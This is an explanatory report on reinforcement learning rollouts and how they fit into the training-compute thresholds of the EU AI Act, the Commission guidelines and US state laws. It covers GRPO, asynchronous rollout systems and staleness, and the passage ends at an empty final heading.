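# Counting reinforcement learning rollouts run on inference hardware as training compute

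## How reinforcement learning uses computing power after pre-training

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into making an AI model, and lawmakers use it to identify models that need closer oversight. It was fairly easy to count for early large language models, because nearly all the arithmetic went into one long run over a fixed body of text. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, go through a further stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, called rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Producing a rollout takes the same kind of computation as answering a customer's question, so a developer can easily record it as ordinary use of the model and leave it out of the training total.

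### Tokens, weights and the two passes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it processes them. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them to process each token.

*Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes how, in a forward pass, a model runs the text so far through all its layers and produces a probability for each possible next token. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next forward pass. None of this changes the weights, which requires a backward pass. The backward pass starts from a measure of how good the output was and works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered that measure. An optimiser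 then adjusts the weights accordingly. A backward pass always follows a forward pass over the same tokens. Training and serving a model therefore both use forward passes, and a chip that runs only forward passes could be doing either.

Pre-training is the first long phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in text. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. Post-training covers every later change to the weights. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own answers. Inference means running a model to produce output without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a question.

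In pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, the text exists before training starts, and most of the compute goes to forward and backward passes over it (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*). Reinforcement learning must first generate much of its training data.

### One step of training on one maths problem

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A small example problem is to count the positive divisors of 360. The right answer is 24.

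The generator, the part of the system that writes rollouts, answers the question eight times. It uses the same weights each time but samples every token at random from the model's probabilities, so the answers differ. Suppose two answers reach 24. Another leaves out 1 and 360 and gets 22, one lists the divisors by hand and misses one, and the remaining four make other mistakes.

Each answer is then scored. For maths problems, DeepSeek compared the final answer with a reference and gave 1 if they matched and 0 if they did not. When no program can check an answer, as with helpfulness in conversation, a grader model scores it.

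GRPO then compares each answer with its group. The quantity it computes is the advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. In the simplest version, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so an unnecessary step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive one.

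The trainer, the other half of the system, then runs forward and backward passes over the eight finished answers and adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the two good answers more probable and those in the six bad answers less probable. To keep one batch from changing the model too much, GRPO clips the ratio between a token's probability under the weights being trained and its probability under the weights that generated it. It also penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

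The system then discards the eight answers, loads the new weights into the generator and samples again. If four of the next eight answers are correct, the average rises to 0.5 and a correct answer gets an advantage of only +1. If all eight are correct, every score equals the average, so the standard deviation is zero and there is no advantage to learn from. Gholipour and colleagues call such a group degenerate and note that it has still used its full generation budget.

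That budget is large relative to the feedback it produces. The maths examples DeepSeek collected for a later fine-tuning stage of R1 averaged about 6,000 tokens. Eight answers of that length total 48,000 tokens, and scoring them adds only a one or a zero for each answer.

GRPO's design shifts more of the computation to generating answers. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often as large as the model, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO saves memory by dropping this network and instead comparing each answer with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. Because this average requires several answers, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and R1 used 16. *Scaling Reinforcement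 Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an industry analysis, gives a range from a few answers to hundreds and calls reinforcement learning "inference heavy" for this reason.

### Why the system has to keep writing new answers

The eight answers are a sample of how the model behaved with its old weights. After an update, the model makes somewhat different mistakes, so further training on the old answers might target errors it no longer makes. The method also becomes less effective as the weights change, because the probability ratios drift away from 1 and clipping removes more tokens from the update.

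*DeepSeekMath* compares two sources of training answers for a model with 1.3 billion weights. Both arms trained only on correct answers, a simpler method than GRPO. One arm drew its answers from the starting model, and the other drew them from the current model as training updated it. Early in training, when the two sources were still nearly the same model, the arms did about equally well on two benchmarks. Later, the arm using the current model did clearly better. The comparison covers only one small model and does not show exactly how quickly answers from an older model become less useful.

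Reinforcement learning runs do not always sample new answers after every update. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per round of sampling. For R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, each round produced 8,192 answers, which the trainer split into 16 batches of 512 and used once each, so new answers arrived after every sixteenth update. The run's 10,400 updates therefore took 650 rounds and about 5.3 million answers. Other systems keep generating answers while the trainer updates, and accept answers from slightly outdated weights. Gholipour and colleagues describe a lag of one step as the usual choice, though training with one method they cover was reportedly stable with a lag of up to 128 steps.

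Reinforcement learning still requires generating answers. In the R1-Zero run, the trainer used only complete answers from the generator, and used each one only once. More training of this kind therefore requires roughly proportionally more generation.

The word "rollout" can confuse anyone reading logs because its meaning varies. Patel and AJ use it in the common sense, for a single attempt, but *DeepSeek-R1* uses it for a whole round of 8,192 answers. A reader who mistook the 650 rounds for 650 answers would undercount the answers by a factor of about eight thousand.

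### Why long answers leave much of the chip idle

A model can process a prompt's tokens all at once because they are already available. This phase is called prefill. In the next phase, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. An answer of 6,000 tokens therefore needs 6,000 forward passes in sequence, and adding hardware does not reduce that number.

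The two phases strain different parts of the chip. In prefill, the chip fetches a block of weights from memory and applies it to many tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that in decode, the chip fetches the same weights for a single token, uses them once and has to fetch them again for the next. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the arithmetic units, therefore limits decode speed. They give a chip's attainable speed as either its peak arithmetic rate or its bandwidth multiplied by the operations it performs per byte fetched, whichever is smaller. Writing one answer involves very few operations per byte, so the second quantity is the limit.

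The smaller Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, takes up about 16 gigabytes, and Nvidia's H100 chip can read at most 3,350 gigabytes a second from its main memory. One pass over the weights therefore takes at least 4.8 thousandths of a second, and a 6,000-token answer takes at least 29 seconds. The arithmetic units spend most of that time waiting, though *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) notes that they keep drawing power. Actual generation is slower. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of about this size writing one answer at a time and found that the H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the much slower L4 reached about 81%, so bandwidth is not the only limit on fast chips.

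Nobody generates rollouts one at a time, though, and this matters for the accounting. The generator writes many answers side by side, so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them, and with a large enough batch much of the work becomes limited by arithmetic after all. Two things spoil the effect:

- For every answer the chip keeps a key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the tokens so far, and rereads it at each step. No other answer can share that reading. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, the cache for one text of 128,000 tokens would come to about 43 gigabytes against 140 for the weights, so four such answers would outweigh the model.
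- Answers differ in length. As the short ones finish, the batch shrinks, until a few stragglers occupy chips that could serve a hundred.

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation*, examined records from production training runs and found that workers commonly started with a batch of 128 answers each. In one trace, from training a 32-billion-weight model, chips spent about half their total time waiting for the slowest worker. When the researchers gave the generator twice as many chips, overall training ran only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. Idle capacity is therefore greatest at the end of each round and much smaller at the start, and a single utilisation figure for "rollouts" averages over both.

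### FLOP, chip-hours and utilisation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and developers report training compute in FLOP. A chip-hour is one accelerator chip occupied for one hour, whatever it does in that hour. Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires the chip's peak FLOP per second and its utilisation, which is the share of that peak that a workload achieves.

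DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Converting chip-hours to FLOP also requires the utilisation rate, the share of a chip's peak speed that is actually used. In one hour, a hypothetical chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second would perform 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP at full utilisation, 1.4 × 10^18 at 40%, and 1.8 × 10^17 at 5%. These percentages are invented, but applying a utilisation rate from pre-training to hours spent on generation can cause an error like the eightfold gap between the last two figures.

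Rollouts can take up most of the chip-hours in a reinforcement learning run but a smaller share of its FLOP. A claim that rollouts are "most of the cost" is therefore unclear unless it gives the unit. Patel and AJ wrote in June 2025 that reinforcement learning used fewer FLOP than pre-training but placed heavy loads on memory.

### Why the law counts FLOP

Regulators care about what a model can do, but a model can't be tested before it exists, and tests of a finished one may miss things. Training compute is a rough substitute because models with more of it have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate it before a run begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission and take on further duties, including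 assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Patel and Singh list GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 at about 6.3 × 10^24, with unconfirmed public estimates for GPT-4 of around 10^25.

Generating rollouts is the slowest part of reinforcement learning and uses the most chip time, but it looks like inference. The forward passes change no weights, and they run on inference engines such as vLLM, which companies also use to serve customers. DeepSeek's framework for R1 has separate modules for rollouts, "inference" (running the grader and reference models), rule-based scoring and training. But rollouts differ from customer traffic because the trainer picks the questions and uses the answers to update the weights, which bears directly on the purpose of the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for generating rollouts. The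 model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the rollouts count as training compute.

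## Where rollouts are generated

In the simplest reinforcement learning set-up, the same chips generate answers and train the model. They generate a batch of answers with an inference engine, switch to the training software to update the weights, and then switch back. This is the usual form of the synchronous design, in which generation and training alternate and every answer comes from the current weights.

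The drawback of synchronous training is that no update can start until the longest answer is finished. Gholipour and colleagues collected measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in a synchronous step. In their own tests, it took 49%, rising to 58% when the answers were longer.

However, synchronous training can also run the two jobs on separate chips. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) includes one synchronous baseline that runs both jobs on the same 24 GPUs (the most common kind of accelerator chip) and another that gives each job its own GPUs and makes each wait for the other. "Synchronous" describes the timing of the two jobs, so a reader of a technical report can't infer from the word whether they shared chips.

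### Running both jobs at once

In the asynchronous design, the generator and the trainer run at the same time on separate chips. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report from Prime Intellect, describes the simplest version. The generator writes a first batch of answers with the starting weights. While the trainer uses that batch to update the weights, the generator writes a second batch with the same starting weights. From then on, the trainer works on answers generated with weights that are one update behind its own. If both jobs take equally long, neither has to wait for the other.

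A method called PipelineRL also removes the boundary between batches. The trainer sends out new weights while answers are still in progress, so the end of an answer can come from newer weights than its beginning. *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, a 2026 analysis by Chen, Cheang and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls this the de facto standard in open-source training. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on that language model, describes a system whose generators run vLLM on their own pool of GPUs and pause briefly when new weights arrive. They then continue the same unfinished answers, keeping the caches that the old weights produced. Each answer carries a label with the version of the weights that generated it.

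Once the two pools are separate, they need only a network connection, and how far apart they can be depends on how quickly new weights must arrive.

### How old the weights may be

Staleness is the gap between the weights that wrote an answer and the weights that learn from it. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, count it as the number of weight versions between an answer's first token and the moment the trainer uses the answer. When the generator is the slower side, their formula for the average is:

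staleness = (C × M ÷ B) + ρ

C is the number of answers in progress at once and B is the number the trainer uses per update. M is the length of the longest answer in a group divided by the average length, and ρ is the generator's speed divided by the trainer's. The first term covers updates that happen while the generator is still writing, and the second covers time in the queue. One of their runs had 120 answers in progress, 240 per update, an M of 1.42 and a ρ of 0.63. The formula gives 0.71 + 0.63 = 1.34 versions, and they measured 1.26. A run with 240 in progress, 120 per update and a somewhat higher ρ came to 3.59. Average answer length doesn't appear in the formula because longer answers slow the updates as much as they slow the writing. All the real runs behind these figures trained one 8-billion-weight model on maths.

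Developers also limit how old an answer can be, and the limits vary widely. Motif's trainer discards answers more than one update old, while Chen and colleagues allowed 16 steps in two of their runs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLAX*, describe a system at Apple in which generators usually fetch every 16th version of the weights and the trainer accepts answers up to 32 versions old. With a 32-billion-weight model, lowering the trainer's limit from 32 to 16 raised the average step time from 45 to 75 seconds, while improvement per step stayed about the same. In a much smaller test, with a 3-billion-weight model and ten training samples, high staleness slowed learning.

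Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues found in *INTELLECT-2* (2025) that a lag of up to four steps did not hurt a model with 1.5 billion weights. Some methods tolerate less lag. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) gives the example of distillation on a student model's own answers, where the student learns from a teacher and needs samples from its current version.

A staleness limit in effect sets a deadline for delivery. In Apple's system, 16 versions at 45 seconds a step take 12 minutes, long enough to send a large file a long distance.

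### What passes between the two sides

The trainer sends weights to the generators, which send back answers and their scores, often with the probability that the generator gave each token. The weights are much more data than the answers. In the INTELLECT-2 run, each version of the 32-billion-weight model was 62 gigabytes, and each round needed 4,096 answers. If every answer had 10,000 tokens, and each token took four bytes for its identity and four for its probability, the answers would total about 0.33 gigabytes before compression.

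GRPO uses the probabilities to calculate the ratio it clips. Inference engines and training software do the arithmetic in slightly different orders, so they can compute different probabilities even with identical weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested how much this matters by building a generator that matches the trainer exactly. The training reward of a 30-billion-weight model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with ordinary vLLM, but reached 0.753 with the matched generator. Some trainers use the generator's probabilities, but Apple's and Prime Intellect's recalculate them, which requires the trainer to run another forward pass over the answers.

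Sending full weights over long distances is slow, but each new version is mostly the same as the old one. Trainers commonly keep weights in a 32-bit format, while generators often use BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so an update of 0.000003 usually leaves the generator's copy unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) used a learning rate (the setting that scales each update) of that size. For every model it tested, more than 98% of the BF16 weights were identical in versions up to eight steps apart.

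The trainer can therefore send only the positions and new values of the weights that changed, and the generator can rebuild the new version exactly. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports about 100 times less communication with this method. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) points out that several such systems must store an earlier copy of the weights to work out what changed. Its own design passes updates between clusters through shared storage.

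Fireworks AI, which sells this kind of infrastructure, has published figures for its own system. In its example, a full copy of the model is 1,024 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) and the average update is 20.3 GiB, or about 2% of that. Over 50 steps, the company reports sending about 94% less data between regions than if it had sent the full model every time. The saving is below 98% because the system also sends a full copy at intervals, and two full copies in the 50 steps would account for the difference. On a 10-gigabit-per-second link, sending the full model would take about 15 minutes, and the average update about 17 seconds.

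### Systems that developers have described

Apple's RLAX runs on TPUs, Google's accelerator chips. The trainer puts new weights on a parameter server, which keeps several versions in memory, and the generators fetch them. A central controller hands out the prompts and collects the answers. RLAX scores answers to programming problems on Amazon's Lambda cloud service, so one training run uses computers in at least two places. Apple adapted its own training software, AXLearn, to do inference, so the generators don't run a separate serving engine such as vLLM.

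Zhou and colleagues designed the system for shared chips. Higher-priority jobs, such as inference, can take the TPUs back at any moment. The controller regularly saves the weights, its place in the list of prompts and the state of its random number generators, then resumes from the last save when chips become free. The same TPU could therefore serve requests and generate rollouts at different times of day. The demonstration run improved an existing 32-billion-weight model on programming problems in 12 hours and 48 minutes on 1,024 TPUs, with equal clusters for training and generation.

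Prime Intellect spread generation out the furthest. For INTELLECT-2, volunteers anywhere could generate answers on their own hardware, including consumer GPUs, while a central cluster did the training. Relay servers took 14 minutes on average to pass on each new version of the weights, and the volunteers' machines uploaded their answers as data files. In the run with shorter answers, enough checked answers for a batch were ready about 22 minutes after a broadcast. The trainer also needed about 22 minutes per round, so it rarely sat idle, but the answers came from weights two rounds old. Because the developer could not trust strangers' machines, each machine also sent compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and a validator checked a sample of them to confirm that the machine had used the right weights.

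Jaghouar and colleagues put the compute used for generation at about 4 to 4.5 times that used for training. Most of that run's computation therefore took place on hardware the developer did not own.

Less detail is available about commercial runs. Fireworks says its system supported the training of Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, and quotes Federico Cassano as saying the run used three and sometimes four clusters around the world. Jaghouar and colleagues name Tülu 3 and Llama 4 as large models trained asynchronously, though asynchronous training can happen within a single building.

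SemiAnalysis ran its own experiments with three open-source systems, Prime RL, verl and slime. All four runs trained models to do programming tasks.

| Model and software | Trainer GPUs | Generator GPUs | Time the trainer spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, Prime RL | 64 | 192 | 30% |
| GLM-5, Prime RL | 128 | 128 | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, verl | 32, later 48 | 24 | 30–60% |
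| Qwen3-235B Thinking, slime | 32 | 64 | 60% |

The generator was the bottleneck in every run, but its share of the GPUs ranged from a third to three quarters. The size of the trainer is therefore a poor guide to the size of the whole system. In the first run, counting only the trainer's GPUs would leave out 192 of the 256. Three of the runs generated answers in FP8, an 8-bit number format, and trained in BF16.

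### Spare serving capacity and cheaper chips

Companies build serving clusters to handle peak demand, so much of the hardware is underused at other times. In *ROSE*, a project of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed a day of production requests on eight H800 chips and found that compute utilisation averaged 18.9%. The test was small and used an 8-billion-weight model, and a large provider's fleet may be busier.

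ROSE uses the idle time for rollouts. Each borrowed GPU holds two models in memory, one serving customers and one in training, and runs only one at a time. Customer requests take priority, and the model in training runs only if customers' response times will stay within their targets. When requests surge, ROSE halves the memory allowance for rollouts and moves interrupted rollouts to other GPUs. It sends weight updates over the ordinary network links between clusters, which takes under 20 seconds even at 20 gigabits per second.

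Gao and colleagues tested the system with recorded customer traffic, on up to 48 training GPUs and a separate cluster of 64 serving GPUs. Training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times faster than in systems with a fixed set of GPUs, and the customer model still met its response-time targets. This is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show that any developer uses it on live traffic. Gao and colleagues say that many AI organisations run separate clusters for reinforcement learning and for serving, under different teams that often work on the same inference engine.

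Other research systems use other sources of capacity. Gholipour and colleagues describe RLBoost, which generates rollouts on GPUs that the cloud provider can take back at short notice, and AReaL-Hex, which divides the work among different types of GPU. *AuroraRL* (2026) keeps the trainer in one well-equipped cluster and places generators with several cloud providers or in several regions. It mixes H100 and A100 chips with the cheaper L40 and allows a lag of exactly one step. *ECHO-2* (2026) also moves generation out of the data centre and lets the user set the staleness limit.

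All of these systems generate rollouts on hardware that can also train models, from top data-centre chips to consumer GPUs. A generator could in principle run on a chip built only for inference, since it never performs a backward pass.

### How rollout generation differs from serving

Even on the same software and chips, generating rollouts differs from serving customers in several ways, which could also serve as audit evidence.

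- **The weights keep changing.** Apple's generators load a new version about every 12 minutes, and INTELLECT-2's received one roughly every 22. A model that serves customers normally keeps the same weights until the company releases an update. Frequent changes also limit caching, because stored results strictly match only the weights that produced them.
- **One prompt gets many answers.** The same prompts also return in later rounds, so the system can use earlier results to predict which will take longest. Customers usually want one answer, and the provider can't know what they will ask next.
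- **The system keeps data that a customer would not need.** This can include the probability of every token, the score and the version of the weights.
- **No user is waiting.** In ROSE's tests, customers' requests had targets such as 100 milliseconds for the first token, while some rollouts took more than 400 seconds. The trainer already holds the whole batch of prompts and can run them in any order.

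Some of these features also occur outside training. A customer who submits a large overnight job isn't waiting for each answer, and a developer testing a finished model may sample every question many times. Weights that change every few minutes are much harder to explain as ordinary service, although a developer that learns from live user traffic could update a model while customers use it.

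## Which rules count rollout generation as training

Laws and guidance on compute thresholds rarely mention rollouts by name. Most refer to compute "used for training", so whether rollouts count depends on whether that phrase covers forward passes that change no weights. The EU has the most detailed rules, and they count rollouts toward its main threshold.

### The EU's two measures

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the cumulative computation used to train a model. Recital 111, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the Act, counts computation for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation (producing training data with a model) and fine-tuning. Recital 97 lists reinforcement learning among the methods developers use to train general-purpose models. Rollouts therefore count as training,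 both because they are part of a training method the Act names and because they are text that a model generates for training.

Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) defines training compute in two ways. Developers use the cumulative measure to determine whether a model poses systemic risk. For models without systemic risk, training compute is only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

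The Commission applies the narrower measure to a lower threshold. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. One model can therefore have two correct compute figures, and a declaration should state which one it gives.

The general rule for the cumulative measure is that developers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission also counts the forward passes that generate synthetic data, unless the data is public. Those passes don't change the model's weights, so counting them removes the main doubt about counting rollouts, which don't change weights either. The annex doesn't use the word "rollout", but it excludes the training of reward models and value functions, which are parts of reinforcement learning systems.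 The Commission evidently considered reinforcement learning and chose not to exclude rollout generation.

The narrower measure is harder to apply. On a strict reading, only the trainer's passes contribute directly to an update, and rollouts contribute indirectly by supplying data. The structure of the annex supports this reading, because the rule on forward passes for synthetic data refers only to cumulative compute. On a broader reading, rollouts contribute directly because the trainer calculates each update from them. The Commission has not said which reading it prefers.

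Counting rollouts can greatly increase a run's training compute figure. For INTELLECT-2, it would multiply the figure by at least five, because Jaghouar and colleagues put the compute for generation at 4 to 4.5 times the compute for training.

Whether rollouts count could also decide which companies have legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose the original took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and a company modifies it using 4 × 10^22 FLOP in the trainer and 1.6 × 10^23 in rollouts. The limit is then 10^23 FLOP, and the company exceeds it only if the rollouts are counted, which brings the total to 2 × 10^23.

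### How the EU text developed, and its legal force

In April 2025, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these parts of the Act, published a draft titled *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope*. The draft counted activities that were part of training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores reflect people's preferences. It also counted activities that fed directly into training, such as synthetic data generation. Rollouts would have counted on either basis.

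The final guidelines dropped the reinforcement learning example but adopted a wider general rule, so the change gives developers no good reason to leave out rollouts when they count training compute.

The draft also excluded methods that improve a model's answers only at inference time, such as scaffolding (software that helps a finished model work through a task). The compute used to generate a long chain of reasoning would therefore count as training compute if the text were a rollout, but not if it were written for a customer.

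At the time, the AI Office believed that pre-training made up the vast majority of a model's total compute. It proposed that developers estimate their pre-training compute in advance and, if the estimate fell below the threshold, keep monitoring the total after pre-training ended. The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. A developer with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of planned rollouts would cross the threshold halfway through the rollouts, even without counting the trainer's compute. Its duty to notify would probably begin earlier, when it settled on the plan.

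The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act based on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. A developer that leaves out rollouts because the guidelines are not binding would be relying on the Court to disagree with the Commission.

The copy used matters when citing the guidelines, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the July 2025 text as a draft that the Commission would formally adopt after translation. In one copy of that text, the definition of training compute is in paragraph 118, but an earlier paragraph refers readers to paragraph 115, so "Annex A.1" is a safer reference than a paragraph number. The official versions, in 24 languages, are on the Commission's publication page,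 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). As of April 2026, its policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentioned no amendment, though the Commission plans to review the guidelines as technology changes.

### A test based on the model's current state

The Commission's Joint Research Centre also published a study by outside experts, whose views are their own. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting computation by default and allowing specific exclusions. For doubtful cases, they ask two questions:

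1. Does the work itself change the weights of the finished model?
2. Does it produce training inputs tailored to this model, because they depend on its weights at that moment?

Computation counts as training if it passes either test. Generating a rollout fails the first but passes the second, because the current weights produce the rollout and the trainer uses it to change them. Erben and colleagues give an example of what should count: reinforcement learning through self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself.

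The study also describes all of this computation as "directly contributing to parameter updates", the phrase the Commission uses for its narrower measure. This somewhat supports including rollouts in the narrower measure too, but the study can't show what the Commission meant.

The main example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely through self-play. Its neural network suggested moves for a position, and Monte Carlo Tree Search explored what might follow and produced better suggestions. The network then trained on those suggestions, which improved the next round of search.

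Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the move took 10^11 FLOP. They call this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 540, which is closer to three. A developer that counted only training would report less than 0.2% of the compute used for each move.

They count the search because it produced positions tailored to the network at that moment, which would be much less useful for training a different network. The same argument applies to rollouts from a language model, though the known ratios of rollout compute to trainer compute are much smaller. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, a developer that counted only the trainer would report about a fifth of the total compute.

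### When a rollout becomes a data set

By contrast, the test excludes the compute used to produce synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train other models. Erben and colleagues compare such data to an ordinary data set. The test is hard to apply when a model's answer is both a rollout and an entry in a reusable data set.

Their own example shows the problem. The Allen Institute for AI trained a version of its Tülu model, with 405 billion weights, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It works as follows:

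1. The developer collects prompts, and several outside models answer them. The model about to be trained answers them too.
2. Another model, such as GPT-4o, scores the answers.
3. The developer selects pairs in which one answer is better than the other.
4. A fixed copy of the model, made before this stage of training, calculates how probable it finds each answer in the pairs.
5. The trainer calculates the same probabilities with the weights it is updating, and uses the comparison to adjust them.

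Erben and colleagues count the last two steps, which they estimate at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the roughly 4 × 10^25 used to train the original model. They don't count the compute that produced the prompts, answers, scores and pairs, because they treat these as reusable.

Some of those answers, however, came from the model about to be trained. R1-Zero's rollouts also came from the model being trained. The main difference is that DeepSeek's system generated new answers after every 16 updates, while this DPO process collected its answers before training started.

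The study doesn't specify how often a model must write new answers for them to count as part of a training loop. A developer that trained in a few large rounds could therefore describe each round's rollouts as a synthetic data set and leave them out of its training compute, even if the computation were identical. The second of the two questions suggests counting them, but the exclusion for reusable data suggests leaving them out.

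Erben and colleagues exclude synthetic data generation, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with recital 111, which lists it among the activities that count. They exclude it partly because an auditor can't easily tell whether a data set contains synthetic text, or which model wrote it. The Commission accepted a similar argument for public synthetic data but counts the generation of private synthetic data. Its measure is cumulative, so a developer can't lower its compute total by relabelling private rollouts as synthetic data.

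Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20% of total training compute, unless the authorities asked for it. They base this figure on the uncertainty in compute estimates, and point out that thresholds usually distinguish models whose compute differs by a factor of ten. Near a threshold, though, leaving out these operations can determine whether a model exceeds it. If pre-training used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and rollouts used 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The rollouts would be 18% of that, so a developer could leave them out and report a figure below 10^25.

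### What industry and academic guidance leaves open

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published the brief *Measuring Training Compute* in May 2024, before OpenAI released o1. The brief does not mention reinforcement learning or synthetic data.

The Forum's reasons for excluding other compute still suggest how rollouts should be treated. It leaves out recomputation, which means calculating intermediate results a second time to save memory, because it doesn't make the model more capable. It leaves out discarded versions of a model because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Neither reason applies to rollouts, which make the model more capable by supplying the information it learns from.

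A developer following the brief could either count rollout generation or leave it out. The Forum accepts two methods, one based on the model's architecture and training settings and the other on chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak speed. If the developer applies an architectural formula only to the tokens that went through the trainer, the total excludes rollout generation. If it adds up chip-days for the whole system, the total includes the generators' work. The Forum also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, a much stricter limit than the 20% in the Joint Research Centre's study. But the limit only helps if the developer has already decided that rollouts belong in the total.

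Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that the Forum's approach would let developers leave out large parts of their work. Their first principle is to count all the technical costs and compute that a developer spends on creating a model. They don't mention rollouts, but this rule would almost certainly include them. They also warn against excluding activities, such as creating data sets, because they are not close enough to the training process.

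Two of their other proposals would help with counting rollouts. They want developers to produce itemised accounts that an auditor can check, and these could list rollouts separately from the trainer's work. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so a company couldn't leave out rollouts by having a partner generate them. Casper and colleagues note that detailed standards would need to cover crowdsourced training, which matters for projects like INTELLECT-2, where volunteers generated the answers.

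They would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that accounting rules don't discourage safety work. This could exempt reinforcement learning rollouts on safety prompts but not those on maths problems. The developer would have to justify the exemption and show that the training didn't also make the model more capable.

Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. An exemption would also be hard to apply when one reinforcement learning batch mixes safety and capability prompts, because the developer would have to divide the trainer's compute as well as the rollouts. The Commission's guidelines do not exempt safety training compute that directly contributes to weight updates. Their wider rule refers to compute that contributes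 to capabilities, so a developer might still argue that it excludes some safety rollouts.

### US state laws

SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI developers, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes computing for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Because the definition includes reinforcement learning without separating its parts, a developer would struggle to argue that only the trainer's computing counts. But the definition doesn't mention rollouts or synthetic data, so it is somewhat uncertain whether computing used to generate data separately from the training loop counts.

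New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 referred only to a model "trained using" more than that, which leaves it unclear whether rollouts count. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

Casper and colleagues note that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, instead had separate thresholds for new models and for further development of models it already covered. Rollouts could matter even more under such a rule, because a developer might use reinforcement learning for most or all of the further development.

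### One model, several totals

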